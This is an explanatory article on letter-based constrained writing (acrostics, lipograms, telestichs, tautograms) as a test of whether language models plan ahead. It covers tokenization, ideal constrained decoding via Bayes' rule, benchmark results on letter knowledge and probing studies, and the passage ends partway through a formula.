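# Acrostics, lipograms and other letter constraints as tests of whether language models plan toward an instructed target

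## What do acrostics and lipograms ask of a language model?

Constrained writing is writing under a rule that ordinary prose does not have to obey, and many of its oldest rules concern letters. An acrostic is a text in which the first letters of successive lines or sentences spell a given word. This one spells CAT:

> Clouds came in over the harbour.
> All the boats turned for home.
> The rain began at six.

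A lipogram is a text that avoids a given letter throughout, as this sentence avoids e:

> Rain was falling on our harbour by six.

People have written acrostics and lipograms for more than two thousand years. Since about 2020 they have also asked language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write them, and the early results were puzzling. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, could rewrite legal prose in plain English but still get a short acrostic wrong. It might have lacked information about spelling, stopped following the rule partway through, or failed to prepare for words it had yet to write. Researchers care most about the last possibility because it bears on whether a system that produces text one piece at a time can plan, and whether an instruction can determine what it plans for.

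Other constraints place the letters elsewhere. In a telestich, the last letters of the lines spell the word. The harbour poem is a telestich as well as an acrostic, since its lines end in r, e and x. In a terminal acrostic, the first letters of the last words of successive sentences spell the word. For example, "The boats lay off the coast. By nine they had all turned away. The rain began at ten" spells CAT through *coast*, *away* and *ten*. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes the terminal acrostic among the rules it combines to test how many a model can follow together. In a tautogram, every word has the same initial, as in "Six ships stayed safely sheltered." Most of these forms have an instructed target, which is a word, letter or length that the prompt requires at a known later point, such as the t that opens the poem's third line or the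 x that ends it.

A lipogram has no such point, and its difficulty depends on the letter. Avoiding z is easy. Avoiding e is much harder. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without that letter. They report that e makes up roughly 12% of the letters in ordinary English and appears in 37.54% of the words in the original novel. If each word independently had that chance of containing an e, an eight-word sentence like the one about the harbour would contain none about once in forty-three tries.

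### How a model writes

Language models read and write tokens. A token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* it averages about four characters in English. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model receives the numbers. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows what happens to a long word, *antidisestablishmentarianism*, in one of the company's encodings:

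| Piece | ant | idis | establishment | ari | anism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 415 | 29207 | 44390 | 3699 | 1042 |

Both of the word's e's are in token 44390, but you can't tell from that number that the token stands for thirteen letters or that two of them are e, just as you can't tell from 415 that the word begins with a. The model uses each number only to look up a list of learned values, the token's embedding, which it then calculates with. If those values contain any information about spelling, the model learned it in training, from text that gave some evidence of how words are spelled.

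A model also has to learn a word's spelling repeatedly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that variants of one word get different tokens, and the variants of its example word involve 22 distinct tokens. The model has to connect all of them with the same spelling.

Writing then goes in a loop. The model takes all the tokens so far, the prompt included, and one pass of calculation through its layers (a forward pass) yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. As *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes the procedure, the model samples one token from this distribution, the token joins the context, and the next pass begins. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities, which *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) writes as

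$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x^{\ell} \mid x^{<\ell}),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the token at position $\ell$ and $x^{<\ell}$ stands for everything before it.

A token drawn in this loop cannot be removed. If the model draws *the* after "Rain was falling on", a lipogram that bans e has failed. The model may go on to write a corrected version, but the first draft is still part of the text. Small risks also add up. If a model leaves just 1% of its probability on words with an e at each step of a hundred-word text, the chance of avoiding e throughout is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the more general criticism that errors in step-by-step prediction accumulate.

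*Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* lists the inability to condition on future tokens as a drawback of the product above. This is right in the narrow sense that the sixth word does not exist when the model calculates its fifth. But the calculation could still take into account what the sixth word might be. For example, the probability of *by* after "Rain was falling on our harbour" could reflect how easily a sentence without the letter e can continue from *by*. Whether it does in a given model has to be tested, because the formula doesn't determine it.

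### Three abilities and one kind of failure

Letter knowledge is the information a model has about the letters in a token or word, whether it is reading the word or about to write it. The acrostic requires this only for first letters. To open the second line with *All*, the model needs some internal representation that *All* begins with a. The lipogram requires more, because an e anywhere in a word breaks the constraint.

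A model may know perfectly how words are spelled and still lose its place in an acrostic. Rule tracking means following the constraint while keeping track of the current position in it. After the poem's first line, the next line must start with A, and the one after that with T. A lipogram has no position to track, but the model must follow the rule at every word, including the hundredth, long after the instruction appeared.

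Lookahead means choosing the present word according to whether later words will be able to satisfy the constraint. If the poem is a telestich, its third line has to end in x, and few English words do. "The rain began at" is a good way to start because *six* can follow. A writer who starts looking for an x only at the end of the line will usually not find one. Lipograms can require lookahead too. Of the twelve hours, only *two*, *four* and *six* lack an e. If the hour had to be seven, the words "Rain was falling on our harbour by" would already be a mistake, or close to one, though they contain no e. The constraints differ a good deal in how much lookahead they require, and an ordinary acrostic requires very little.

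Suppose a model, told to avoid the letter e, writes "Rain was falling on the harbour by six." The word *the* could have appeared for several reasons, and the sentence alone doesn't show which is right. The model may not have represented the fact that *the* contains an e. It may have represented that fact, but the instruction had too little influence by the fifth word. It may have begun a phrase in which *the* was by far the most natural next word, when a different opening would have avoided the problem. Or it may have given *the* a probability of only one in a hundred, and the word was selected by chance.

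Real failures can also come from something as simple as formatting. The appendix to *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, labels one example "Acrostic Planning Failure". The prompt called for eight lines on the novel *Macunaíma* whose initials form CÉU, "sky". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, put a heading on top, beginning with the # sign that marks headings in plain text. The acrostic counted as broken because the first character was # instead of C. Under the heading, the lines begin C, É, U, and then C, E, U again. For the É, the model wrote *Éntidade*, adding an accent that the Portuguese word for "entity" does not have. So it had the letters and kept its place in the sequence. The fault was a formatting habit that showed up on five different acrostic prompts, and "planning" seems the wrong name for it.

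The opposite error is also possible, where a text passes the test but fails the intended task. Balasubramanian and colleagues first told models to rewrite a text "without using the letter e", and the models often just deleted the e's, leaving damaged words. A program that counts e's would give such a text a perfect score. The researchers got better results when they asked for a paraphrase without any *words* containing the letter. The first wording had apparently given the models a different task from the one intended, and the e-count would not have revealed this, whether the models passed or failed.

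### From a tied-down key to GPT-3

Human writers have trouble with these rules even though they can spell. Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby* (1939) is a novel of over 50,000 words written to avoid the letter e. In the introduction, Wright explains that he tied down the E type-bar on his typewriter to block accidental e's, of which he says there were many. This helped him keep track of the rule, though Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a few e's got through. He still had to find ways to write without *the*, *he* and every past tense in *-ed*. The harbour sentence uses "was falling" for a similar reason, because *fell* contains an e.

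Georges Perec also avoided the letter e in *La Disparition* (1969), a French novel of some 300 pages about the search for a missing man, and Gilbert Adair did so again in his English translation, *A Void* (1995). Perec belonged to Oulipo, a group of French authors who wrote under various constraints. World Wide Words' *Lipogrammatist*, a short article on the history of the term, includes a paragraph without the letter e to show that a good author can keep this up for a while, but the prose soon sounds peculiar.

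Early testers of GPT-3 found that it was much better than GPT-2 at parody and satire, but had improved much less at rhymes, puns, anagrams and acrostics. One early diagnosis blamed tokenization, the splitting of text into pieces called tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary held about 50,000 tokens, and two rhyming words might share none of them, so the model could learn only indirectly that they rhyme, more or less by memorising the pair. The evidence for this diagnosis was stronger for spelling than for sound. GPT-3 did better at anagrams when testers put spaces between the letters, which gives each letter its own token, and acrostics that failed in normal spelling worked once the prompt exposed the relevant letters. Neither spaced letters nor phonetic notation improved rhyming by a comparable amount. The diagnosis still covered both spelling and sound, and it came with a forecast that larger models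 using the same kind of encoding would rhyme only slightly better.

As a forecast about behaviour, this has not held up. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) used a pronouncing dictionary to count the words that recent open models rhyme in their poems. It counted only rhymes at most two lines apart, and the totals ranged from 3,794 distinct words for Qwen3 4B to 6,929 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model produced at least 9,817 distinct rhyming pairs. Qwen3 4B has around 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), against GPT-3's 175 billion, so size cannot be the whole explanation. However, the counts do not distinguish a model that has memorised ten thousand pairs from one with a general grasp of sound, and they do not show how often attempted rhymes failed.

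*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that people still widely attribute spelling failures to tokenization, and proposes adding information about a token's first 16 bytes to its embedding. But its own claim is milder. It says that the missing letters make learning less efficient, and that a model can still learn them given enough data. Some models have learned them. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled out 94.41% of single tokens without a mistake, while Amber-6.7B spelled out 58.86%.

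The other early diagnosis was that GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did not anticipate their own later words. On this view, they picked a plausible next word each time, and any apparent foresight was a by-product. Part of the argument came from verse. In a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle, the first line ends in *shell* and the second in *tell*. *Shell* suits a poem about a turtle, but *tell* fits much less well and shifts the poem from the animal's anger to its inability to explain itself. The second word of a rhyming pair seemed in general to fit worse than the first, as one would expect if the model chose the first word without planning a rhyme for it. Some lines do appear to lead up to their rhyme. The poem's closing couplet rhymes *true* with *you*, and the word before *you* is *with*, which few other rhymes for *true* could follow. But poems in the training data would make phrases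 ending in *you* probable after a line ending in *true*, which would produce the same effect without any foresight.

The rest of the argument came from scrambled sentences. Given the words *broke he saw the*, GPT-4 reliably failed to find "he broke the saw" and tended to use *saw* as the verb. "He saw" is an ordinary start, but it leaves only *the* and *broke*, and "he saw the broke" is barely English. The same models could still recognise a correct solution when given one.

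The scrambled sentences are much better evidence than the weak rhymes. The tokenization diagnosis would also explain a weak second rhyme, because a model that has memorised few rhymes has little choice by the time it needs one. Unscrambling uses whole, common words, and their spelling hardly matters. Even so, it showed a lack of lookahead on only one kind of puzzle, in models that are now several years old. In a related puzzle, GPT-4 had to order three functions to reach a given number. It failed when it answered straight away and succeeded when told to try out several orders in writing first. The argument also came with the caveat that models might fail such tasks for other reasons, and might look ahead in some settings and not in others. An acrostic would have been a poor test of whether they look ahead, since each of its letters falls on the first word of a line, where almost nothing needs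 preparing.

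## How much lookahead does each letter constraint need?

Some letter constraints require a writer to plan several words ahead, while others need almost no planning. To compare them, it helps to know what a writer with perfect lookahead would do at every word, which probability theory specifies exactly.

In rejection sampling, a model writes many complete texts with no instruction about the constraint, every text that breaks it is thrown away, and one of the rest is picked at random. The result always satisfies the constraint and otherwise keeps the model's own preferences, so if one surviving text was twice as likely as another before, it still is. The method is impractical when the constraint is hard. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that if each of $d$ tokens breaks the rule with probability $p$, the average number of attempts is about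 $1/(1-p)^d$. If words containing "e" came up as often as they do in *The Great Gatsby*, a hundred-word lipogram avoiding that letter would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ attempts.

A writer who wants the same texts without the waste needs to know how likely each next token is, given the text so far and given that the finished text satisfies C. Bayes' theorem supplies this in two lines:

$$p(x^{\ell} \mid x^{<\ell}, C) = \frac{p(x^{\ell} \mid x^{<\ell})\; p(C \mid x^{<\ell}, x^{\ell})}{p(C \mid x^{<\ell})}$$

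$$p(C \mid x^{<\ell}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x^{<\ell})\; p(C \mid x^{<\ell}, v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is the same whichever token comes next, so dividing by it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal rule multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the chance that the text will satisfy C after that token, then renormalises. That chance, $p(C \mid x^{<\ell}, x^{\ell})$, is the lookahead term.

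The rule is well known in research on making models produce valid program code and other structured text, where C is usually a grammar. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) treats constrained writing as conditioning a model on C in this way. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the lookahead term "expected future grammaticality". *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, "expected future potential", which also covers constraints that a text can satisfy to a degree. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) derives the rule from Bayes' theorem as above and calls the term a survival probability.

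A grammar from Park and colleagues is small enough to check the rule by counting. It allows the string 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1, which makes 17 strings. Suppose a model picks each digit by a fair coin toss. After a first 0, the other four digits must all be 0, and the chance of that is 1/16. After a first 1, any continuation will do. The rule therefore gives a first 0 the probability

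$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16}}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac{1}{17},$$

which is right, because one of the 17 equally likely strings begins with 0.

Nobody can compute this sum for real text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ continuations of ten tokens, and Park and colleagues explain that the sum can't generally be broken into smaller ones, because the network computes the last token's probability from every token before it. Some decoding methods approximate the lookahead term, but here the exact rule is useful mainly as a standard of comparison.

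### Boston, Las and Denver

Suppose a model is writing a lipogram that bans e, and the text so far is "Tom is living in". The model has three candidates for the next word. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Boston | Las | Denver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Probability after removing words with an e | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Lookahead term: chance of finishing without an e | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 |
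| Probability under the ideal rule | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |

The second row shows the result of a letter filter, which is software that removes tokens with forbidden letters from the model's choices before each draw. The filter removes *Denver* and raises the probabilities of the other two tokens. This makes *Las* more likely because it contains no e, even though it usually leads to *Vegas*, which contains one.

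The ideal rule is easier to understand by counting whole texts. Out of a thousand, 300 continue with *Boston*, and 270 of those finish without an e. Another 400 continue with *Las*, but only 8 of those finish without an e. The other 300 continue with *Denver*, so they all contain one. Of the 278 texts without an e, 270, or 97%, have Tom living in Boston.

Suppose the model chooses this one word by one of the methods in the table and then continues writing as usual. With the ordinary probabilities, the text ends up without an e 28% of the time. Removing *Denver*, which contains an e, raises this to 40%, and the ideal rule raises it to 87%. Most of the available improvement at this word, 47 of 59 percentage points, therefore comes from lookahead and can't be gained by checking the word's own letters.

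The filter is a crude version of the ideal rule, with the lookahead term set to 0 for forbidden tokens and 1 for all others. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes the same fault in grammar-enforcing software, which checks whether the text conforms so far but ignores how likely a valid ending is. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) defines both distributions. The filtered one rescales probabilities at each token, whereas the ideal one rescales them once, over complete texts.

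The ordinary probabilities come from a model that has not been given the rule. Putting the rule in the prompt changes them directly, because the model conditions on the prompt, and the table then provides reference points. If an instructed model still gives *Denver* 0.30, it has failed at letter knowledge or rule tracking. If it drops *Denver* but gives *Las* 0.57, it has applied the rule to the letters of the next word without looking ahead. If it gives *Boston* 0.97, its behavior matches perfect lookahead. It may have represented *Vegas* internally before choosing between *Boston* and *Las*, or it may have learned from lipograms in its training text that *Las* is a bad choice in them. Both would produce the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone can't show whether the model planned.

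### Dead ends

A dead end is a point where every natural continuation breaks the constraint, although nothing written so far has broken it. At that point, the lookahead term in the ideal rule is close to zero, but a letter filter has had nothing to remove. *Las* is very nearly a dead end. A writer who remembers the rule in time can still continue with *Palmas*, which keeps to the lipogram but places Tom in the Canary Islands instead.

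Place names produce many such traps because their words come in a fixed order. *Los* is about as bad as *Las*, since *Angeles* usually follows. *San* is much safer, because *Francisco* and *Antonio* have no e. Grammar can have the same effect. "It was by far" has no e, but *the* is the obvious next word, and a writer who can't use it has to find something like "my worst trip".

A language model can also reach a dead end inside a word. The first two tokens of *antidisestablishmentarianism*, *ant* and *idis*, contain no e, but a model that has written both is committed to a third token that contains two. Lew and colleagues found similar dead ends when they limited word length. They gave a model the prompt "The Fed says" and used software to remove any token that would make a word longer than five letters. The model wrote *mortg*, *infl* and *meet*, which were short enough, but their natural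 completions, such as *mortgage* and *inflation*, were too long.

A dead end is the extreme case. Allowed tokens usually differ less than *Boston* and *Las* do in how easily the text can continue from them, and sometimes they don't differ at all. Alpay and Senturk prove that the filter and the ideal rule agree exactly when the lookahead term is the same after every allowed token. They also use the ratio of the term's largest value to its smallest to bound how far apart the two can be. For *Boston* and *Las*, this ratio is 0.90 to 0.02, or 45. When the ratio is close to 1, lookahead makes almost no difference, even if the constraint is hard to satisfy.

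This suggests comparing constraints by how far ahead a writer has to look, measured as the distance from the first choice that matters to the word where the constraint binds. A constraint binds at a word if the letters of that word can break it. An earlier choice matters if the lookahead term varies a lot between the allowed options. For *Las* and *Vegas*, the distance is one word.

The measure depends on the model as well as the constraint, because the lookahead term is a probability under that model. If a model wrote about Las Palmas as often as Las Vegas, *Las* would be much less likely to lead it to break the constraint. So any comparison assumes something about ordinary English prose, and a few of the differences below result from which words English happens to have.

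### Acrostics and terminal acrostics

An ordinary acrostic constrains the first word of each line. In the harbour poem that spells CAT, the second line has to begin with *a*, and the first line has little effect on whether it can. An uninstructed model might begin a line with *a* only one time in ten, but if that probability is about the same after "Clouds came in over the harbour" as after "Clouds came in over the bay", the lookahead term cancels when the rule renormalises. At the start of the second line, a writer can remove every word that does not begin with *a* and choose normally from the rest. *All*, *After*, *At* and *A* remain, and a sentence can continue easily from any of them.

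Rule tracking and knowledge of initials are therefore nearly enough for an acrostic. The model has to split the target word into its letters, which requires some knowledge of spelling because a word like CAT may be a single token. It also has to know which letter comes next and which words begin with it.

There are a few exceptions. If the acrostic spells LUX, the third line must begin with x, so a writer might mention somebody called Xavier in the first line to begin the third with his name. In verse whose sentences run across line breaks, the first word of a line has to continue a sentence as well as begin with the right letter. The writer can usually wait for a suitable word and break the line just before it. For example, "All the boats turned back before the rain" can break before the second *the* if the next line must begin with t. That requires one word of lookahead, since the model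 has to write the break before it writes *the*.

A small change to the rule makes lookahead much more important. Another constraint in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* requires the first words of successive sentences to be in alphabetical order. Like an acrostic, it restricts the first word of each sentence and requires knowing which letters words begin with. But the writer has to choose the letters, and each choice restricts the later ones. If the prompt also requires six sentences and the first begins with *When*, a perfectly good opening, the other five can begin only with the last few letters of the alphabet.

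In a terminal acrostic, the constraint binds at the last word of each sentence. This one spells SUN:

> We reached the coast by six. Nobody had brought an umbrella. It rained until noon.

The second sentence has to end in a word beginning with u. In this example, the model has written "Nobody had brought" and its three candidates for the next word are *a*, *any* and *an*. The probabilities are again invented.

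| | a | any | an |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Lookahead term: chance that the sentence ends in a u-word | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Probability under the ideal rule | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

None of the three words breaks the constraint, because letters in the middle of the sentence don't count, so a letter filter would leave all three probabilities unchanged. The ideal rule nearly always picks *an*, because an *umbrella* is something people are likely to have forgotten in the rain. With *a*, the sentence could still end in *uniform* or *ukulele*, which begin with a u but sound as if they begin with a y, though people are less likely to bring these to the coast.

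The preparation starts before the article. "Nobody had brought" is a better beginning than "Nobody had slept" because *brought* takes an object, and the object can be an umbrella. The first sentence also helps by putting people outdoors. In the third sentence, "It rained until" can be followed by a time of day, and *noon*, *nine* and *nightfall* all begin with n. The whole sentence can lead to its last word in this way, and the earliest useful choice is perhaps four or five words before it.

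However, a writer with very little lookahead can satisfy a terminal acrostic in two ways. One is to keep writing until a word with the right initial happens to come up where the sentence can end, and stop there. The other is to write a sentence without planning its ending and then add a word with the right initial, as in "The boats turned for home, unfortunately" for the letter u. *Sadly* would work for s and *nonetheless* for n. A text in which every sentence ended like this would read badly, but it would pass a program that checks only initials.

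*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* fixes the number of sentences in its terminal acrostic but not their lengths, so the models it tests can postpone the required word or add it at the end. It still reports a much lower pass rate for this constraint than for the ordinary acrostic. A stricter test would also fix the number of words in each sentence. If the second sentence must have exactly five words, the writer knows from the start where the u-word has to go and can't do either.

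Combining two easy rules can also produce a terminal acrostic. The same benchmark includes a rule that the last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next. If the sentences must also form an ordinary acrostic on SUN, the second has to begin with a u-word, so the first has to end with that word. Neither rule alone sets a letter for the end of the first sentence, but together they require the writer to prepare for the u.

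Telestichs bind at the ends of lines too, but they depend on last letters. A telestich on SUN might run:

> The rain had soaked our boots.
> There was a towel for you.
> We all slept until ten.

The letter affects the difficulty much more here than it does in a terminal acrostic. Most English plurals end in s, so the first line could have ended in dozens of ways. Many words also end in n. Very few common words end in u, and apart from *you* they are mostly nouns such as *menu*, *flu* and *plateau*, which fit only certain subjects. The second line has to lead up to one of these words. "There was a towel for" leaves room for *you*, while "There was a towel on the" probably leads to *chair*. It is also harder to fix the line by adding a word at the end. *Again* and *afterwards* work for n and s, but u requires something more awkward, like "I tell you".

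### Rules that apply to every word

A lipogram constrains every word, so a long one gives the writer many chances to fail, but the lookahead it needs varies greatly with the banned letter. If the rule bans z, almost any sentence can continue without one, and the lookahead term is close to 1 after every allowed token. The writer mostly just has to avoid words like *zoo* and *size* when they come up. A ban on e rules out *the*, *he*, *she*, *they*, *we*, *me*, *be* and *were*, so many ordinary constructions run into a banned word almost immediately.

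Results for different letters are therefore not comparable as measures of lookahead. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* draws the banned letters for its main tests from the fifth to the fifteenth most common in English. This range excludes e, the hardest letter to avoid, and letters so rare that banning them would hardly matter.

Most dead ends in a lipogram are local. Choosing *Las* or a construction such as "by far" matters at the next word. Early choices can matter much later when the content is fixed. If a story written without e has to end by revealing that the culprit is the butler, the writer should give him another job in the first chapter, because "butler" contains an e. Without such a requirement, a writer who reaches a difficult point can usually change the subject.

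To write a tautogram such as "Six ships stayed safely sheltered", a writer has to remember only one letter and check only the first letter of each word. But the constraint rules out most of the vocabulary, including most short grammatical words. If the letter is *s*, the writer cannot use *a* or *the*. A singular noun like *ship* usually needs one of them, so a sentence that calls for a singular noun can fail before the noun appears. The plural *ships* avoids this problem. The choice of verb also matters, because *stayed* can end a sentence but *searched* tends to need *for*, which is not allowed.

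These effects span perhaps one to three words and also depend on the letter. With t, a writer has *the*, *to*, *that*, *this*, *they* and *then*, and can write "The tired travellers took the train to Toronto" without much trouble.

Alphabet-cycling initials combine some of these difficulties. The first word begins with a, the second with b, and so on, with a again after z. For example:

> A boat came down each Friday, going home in January.

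In an abecedarian, where each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, the rule is harder to track than in a tautogram because the required letter changes at every word, and one mistake in counting can put all the following words on the wrong letters. The writer needs to look ahead mostly for grammar. *The* is available only once in every 26 words. A writer who uses *gives* at g needs an object beginning with h, and *him* or *her* will do. A writer who uses *gets* there may want *the* next, but t comes thirteen letters after g.

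The cycle also requires the twenty-fourth word to begin with x, which is difficult but only affects texts of at least 24 words. In principle, the writer knows about this requirement from the beginning, but a list of names can satisfy it without much planning. For example, "Tom, Una, Victor, Will, Xavier, Yusuf, Zoe" goes from t to z and needs hardly any grammar. To use this list, the writer has to choose it about four words before x.

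### The constraints compared

The distances in the table are rough estimates for ordinary English prose, and an unusual letter or subject can change them.

| Constraint | Letter knowledge needed | What the writer must track | Distance from the first choice that matters to the word where the constraint binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acrostic | First letters, and the spelling of the target word | Which letter is due and where a line begins | Practically none; one word if sentences run across lines |
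| First words in alphabetical order | First letters and the order of the alphabet | The last initial used and how many sentences remain | Up to several sentences, if the number of sentences is fixed |
| Terminal acrostic | First letters, and the spelling of the target word | Which letter is due and whether the sentence is about to end | About one to five words, less if the writer can add a word at the end |
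| Telestich | Last letters, and the spelling of the target word | Which letter is due and whether the line is about to end | About one to five words, with fewer ways out for rare endings |
| Lipogram without e | Every letter of every word | The banned letter, throughout the text | One token to a few words |
| Lipogram without z | Every letter of every word | The banned letter, throughout the text | Practically none |
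| Tautogram | First letters | The required letter, throughout the text | About one to three words |
| Alphabet-cycling initials | First letters and the order of the alphabet | The next letter, which changes at every word | About one to four words |

A constraint that requires more letter knowledge doesn't necessarily require more lookahead. A lipogram without z requires information about every letter in every word but hardly any lookahead. A terminal acrostic requires knowing only words' first letters, but it can require looking ahead over a whole sentence. Comparing it with an ordinary acrostic is useful because the two use the same letters and differ only in where those letters appear.

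It also means that success at an ordinary acrostic is weak evidence of lookahead. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a model with lookahead would succeed than one without. Suppose that a model with good letter knowledge and rule tracking completes 95% of ordinary acrostics without any lookahead, and would complete 99% with perfect lookahead. One success then multiplies the odds in favour of lookahead by 99/95, or about 1.04. If the figures for a terminal acrostic with fixed sentence lengths were 5% and 90%, one success would multiply the odds by 18. These percentages are also invented, and the real ones depend on the model. But the ratio for an ordinary acrostic has to stay close to 1 as long as a writer can wait until the start of a line to think about its first letter. For the same reason, a model that fails at ordinary acrostics has probably misspelled something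 or lost track of its position, and may still be able to look ahead.

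## What do language models know about the letters in their tokens?

Letter knowledge covers four abilities, and a model can have one without another, so how much a model seems to know about letters depends a good deal on the test.

| Ability | With *umbrella* | Where a constraint relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling a word out | Write u, m, b, r, e, l, l, a | Splitting the target word of an acrostic into letters |
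| Naming the first letter | Answer "u" | Checking a line of an acrostic or a word of a tautogram |
| Detecting a letter | Answer yes for e and no for t | Checking a word of a lipogram |
| Choosing a word by its letters | Write *umbrella* when a u-word is due | Writing under any of these rules |

The first three apply to a word already in the text, whereas choosing has to happen before the word exists. At the start of the second line of the CAT poem, the model has no word to spell or inspect. It has to make *All*, *After* and *At* more probable and thousands of other tokens less probable. Most benchmarks test words that the model can read, so their scores are only indirect evidence about constrained writing.

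### Spelling a word and finding a letter in it

Edman, Schmid and Fraser's *EXECUTE* (2025) extends their earlier benchmark, *CUTE* (2024), from English and Russian to eight languages. Both test whether a model can spell words, join spelled letters back together, detect letters, and insert, delete, replace or swap them. Nearly every letter task has a matching task that uses whole words. For example, the question of whether there is a c in *there* is matched with whether there is a *the* in "the sky is blue". A model that passes the word task understands this kind of question, so if it fails the letter task, the problem is probably with letters.

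EXECUTE takes its words from 5,000 simple stories and puts four worked examples in each prompt. These are some of its English results, in percent:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word out | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Detect a letter in a word | 68.0 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Detect a word in a sentence | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter after each copy of another | 9.2 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
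| Insert a word after each copy of another | 86.7 | 96.6 | 97.6 |

Random guessing would get half of the detection questions right, so if Gemma guessed whenever it couldn't answer, its score of 68.0% would mean that it could answer only 36% of them. Qwen does far better with less than half of Llama's parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the weakness. Inserting letters remains very hard for all three models. Edman and colleagues had also tested the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CUTE, where it improved on every task but was still weak at inserting and swapping letters.

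Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, found a similar gap. Gemma 2 9B spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token English words correctly, but it often detected letters that were not there. For some letters, false positives outnumbered true positives by more than ten to one.

That ratio can be high even when a model is right about most words, because few words contain a rare letter. Suppose 20 words in a thousand contain the letter. A model that finds all 20, but also answers yes for 210 of the other 980, has a ratio of 10.5 to one and is still right about 79% of the words. The 68.0% from EXECUTE, which tested the same model on different words, better measures how far detection lags behind spelling.

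Xiong and colleagues also give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether *hello* contains an a. The model answered yes before writing out any letters that might have corrected it. It then went through the five letters, correctly noted that each one was not an a, and concluded that the a was the fifth letter.

The number of forward passes probably explains much of this. When a model spells a word, it gets a new pass for every letter, and each letter it writes becomes a token it can read. But it has to produce a yes-or-no answer in a single pass. Models that write out their reasoning can spell the word first, and *SubTokenTest* (2026) attributes GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1's over DeepSeek-V3, to this reasoning. This reasoning often uses tens or hundreds of times as many tokens. When the testers cut the reasoning budget of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, its accuracy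 dropped sharply.

Prompting can have the same effect. When Xiong and colleagues had models split a word into letters, edit the letters and then rebuild the word, GPT-3.5's accuracy at inserting letters rose from 16.2% to 89.8%. But a model that writes a lipogram without these steps chooses each token in one pass and can't spell out the candidates first, so scores obtained after spelling overstate the letter knowledge it can use when choosing a token.

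These scores also come from older models. The three models in the table date from 2024, and the newest OpenAI model in SubTokenTest is GPT-5, from 2025. The frontier models of 2026 may well detect letters much better without spelling words out, but we can't tell from these scores.

### Letter information in the embeddings

The obvious place to look for a model's letter knowledge is the token's embedding. Researchers look with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained one for each letter of the alphabet. Each probe took a token's embedding and classified the token as containing the letter or not. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about 6 billion parameters, the probes reached F1 scores of roughly 0.83 to 0.94. (F1 combines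 the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

Those probes were small neural networks, which can pick up complicated patterns. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB tried something simpler. An embedding in GPT-J is a list $x$ of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe learns a second list $w$ and a constant $b$, and answers yes when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0.$$

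We can think of the list $w$ as a direction, and the probe measures how far an embedding points in that direction. These linear probes did nearly as well as the neural networks.

However, GPT-J itself did not do much better than guessing on the same questions. When MW and JB asked it whether a token contained a given letter and allowed one token for the answer, it mostly answered yes. It often succeeded when they asked it to spell the token or list its letters. So the embeddings contained information about which letters were present, but the model failed to use it when answering in one pass.

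First letters were much easier. MW and JB trained another 26 linear probes for first letters and, for each token, chose the letter whose probe direction was closest to the token's embedding. This was correct for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made up only of letters. When prompted with two examples, GPT-J named the first letter correctly for about 96.7%.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, MW and JB changed the embeddings and looked at the answers. For a token with embedding $x$ and a first-letter direction $w$, they computed

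$$x' = x - k\,\frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

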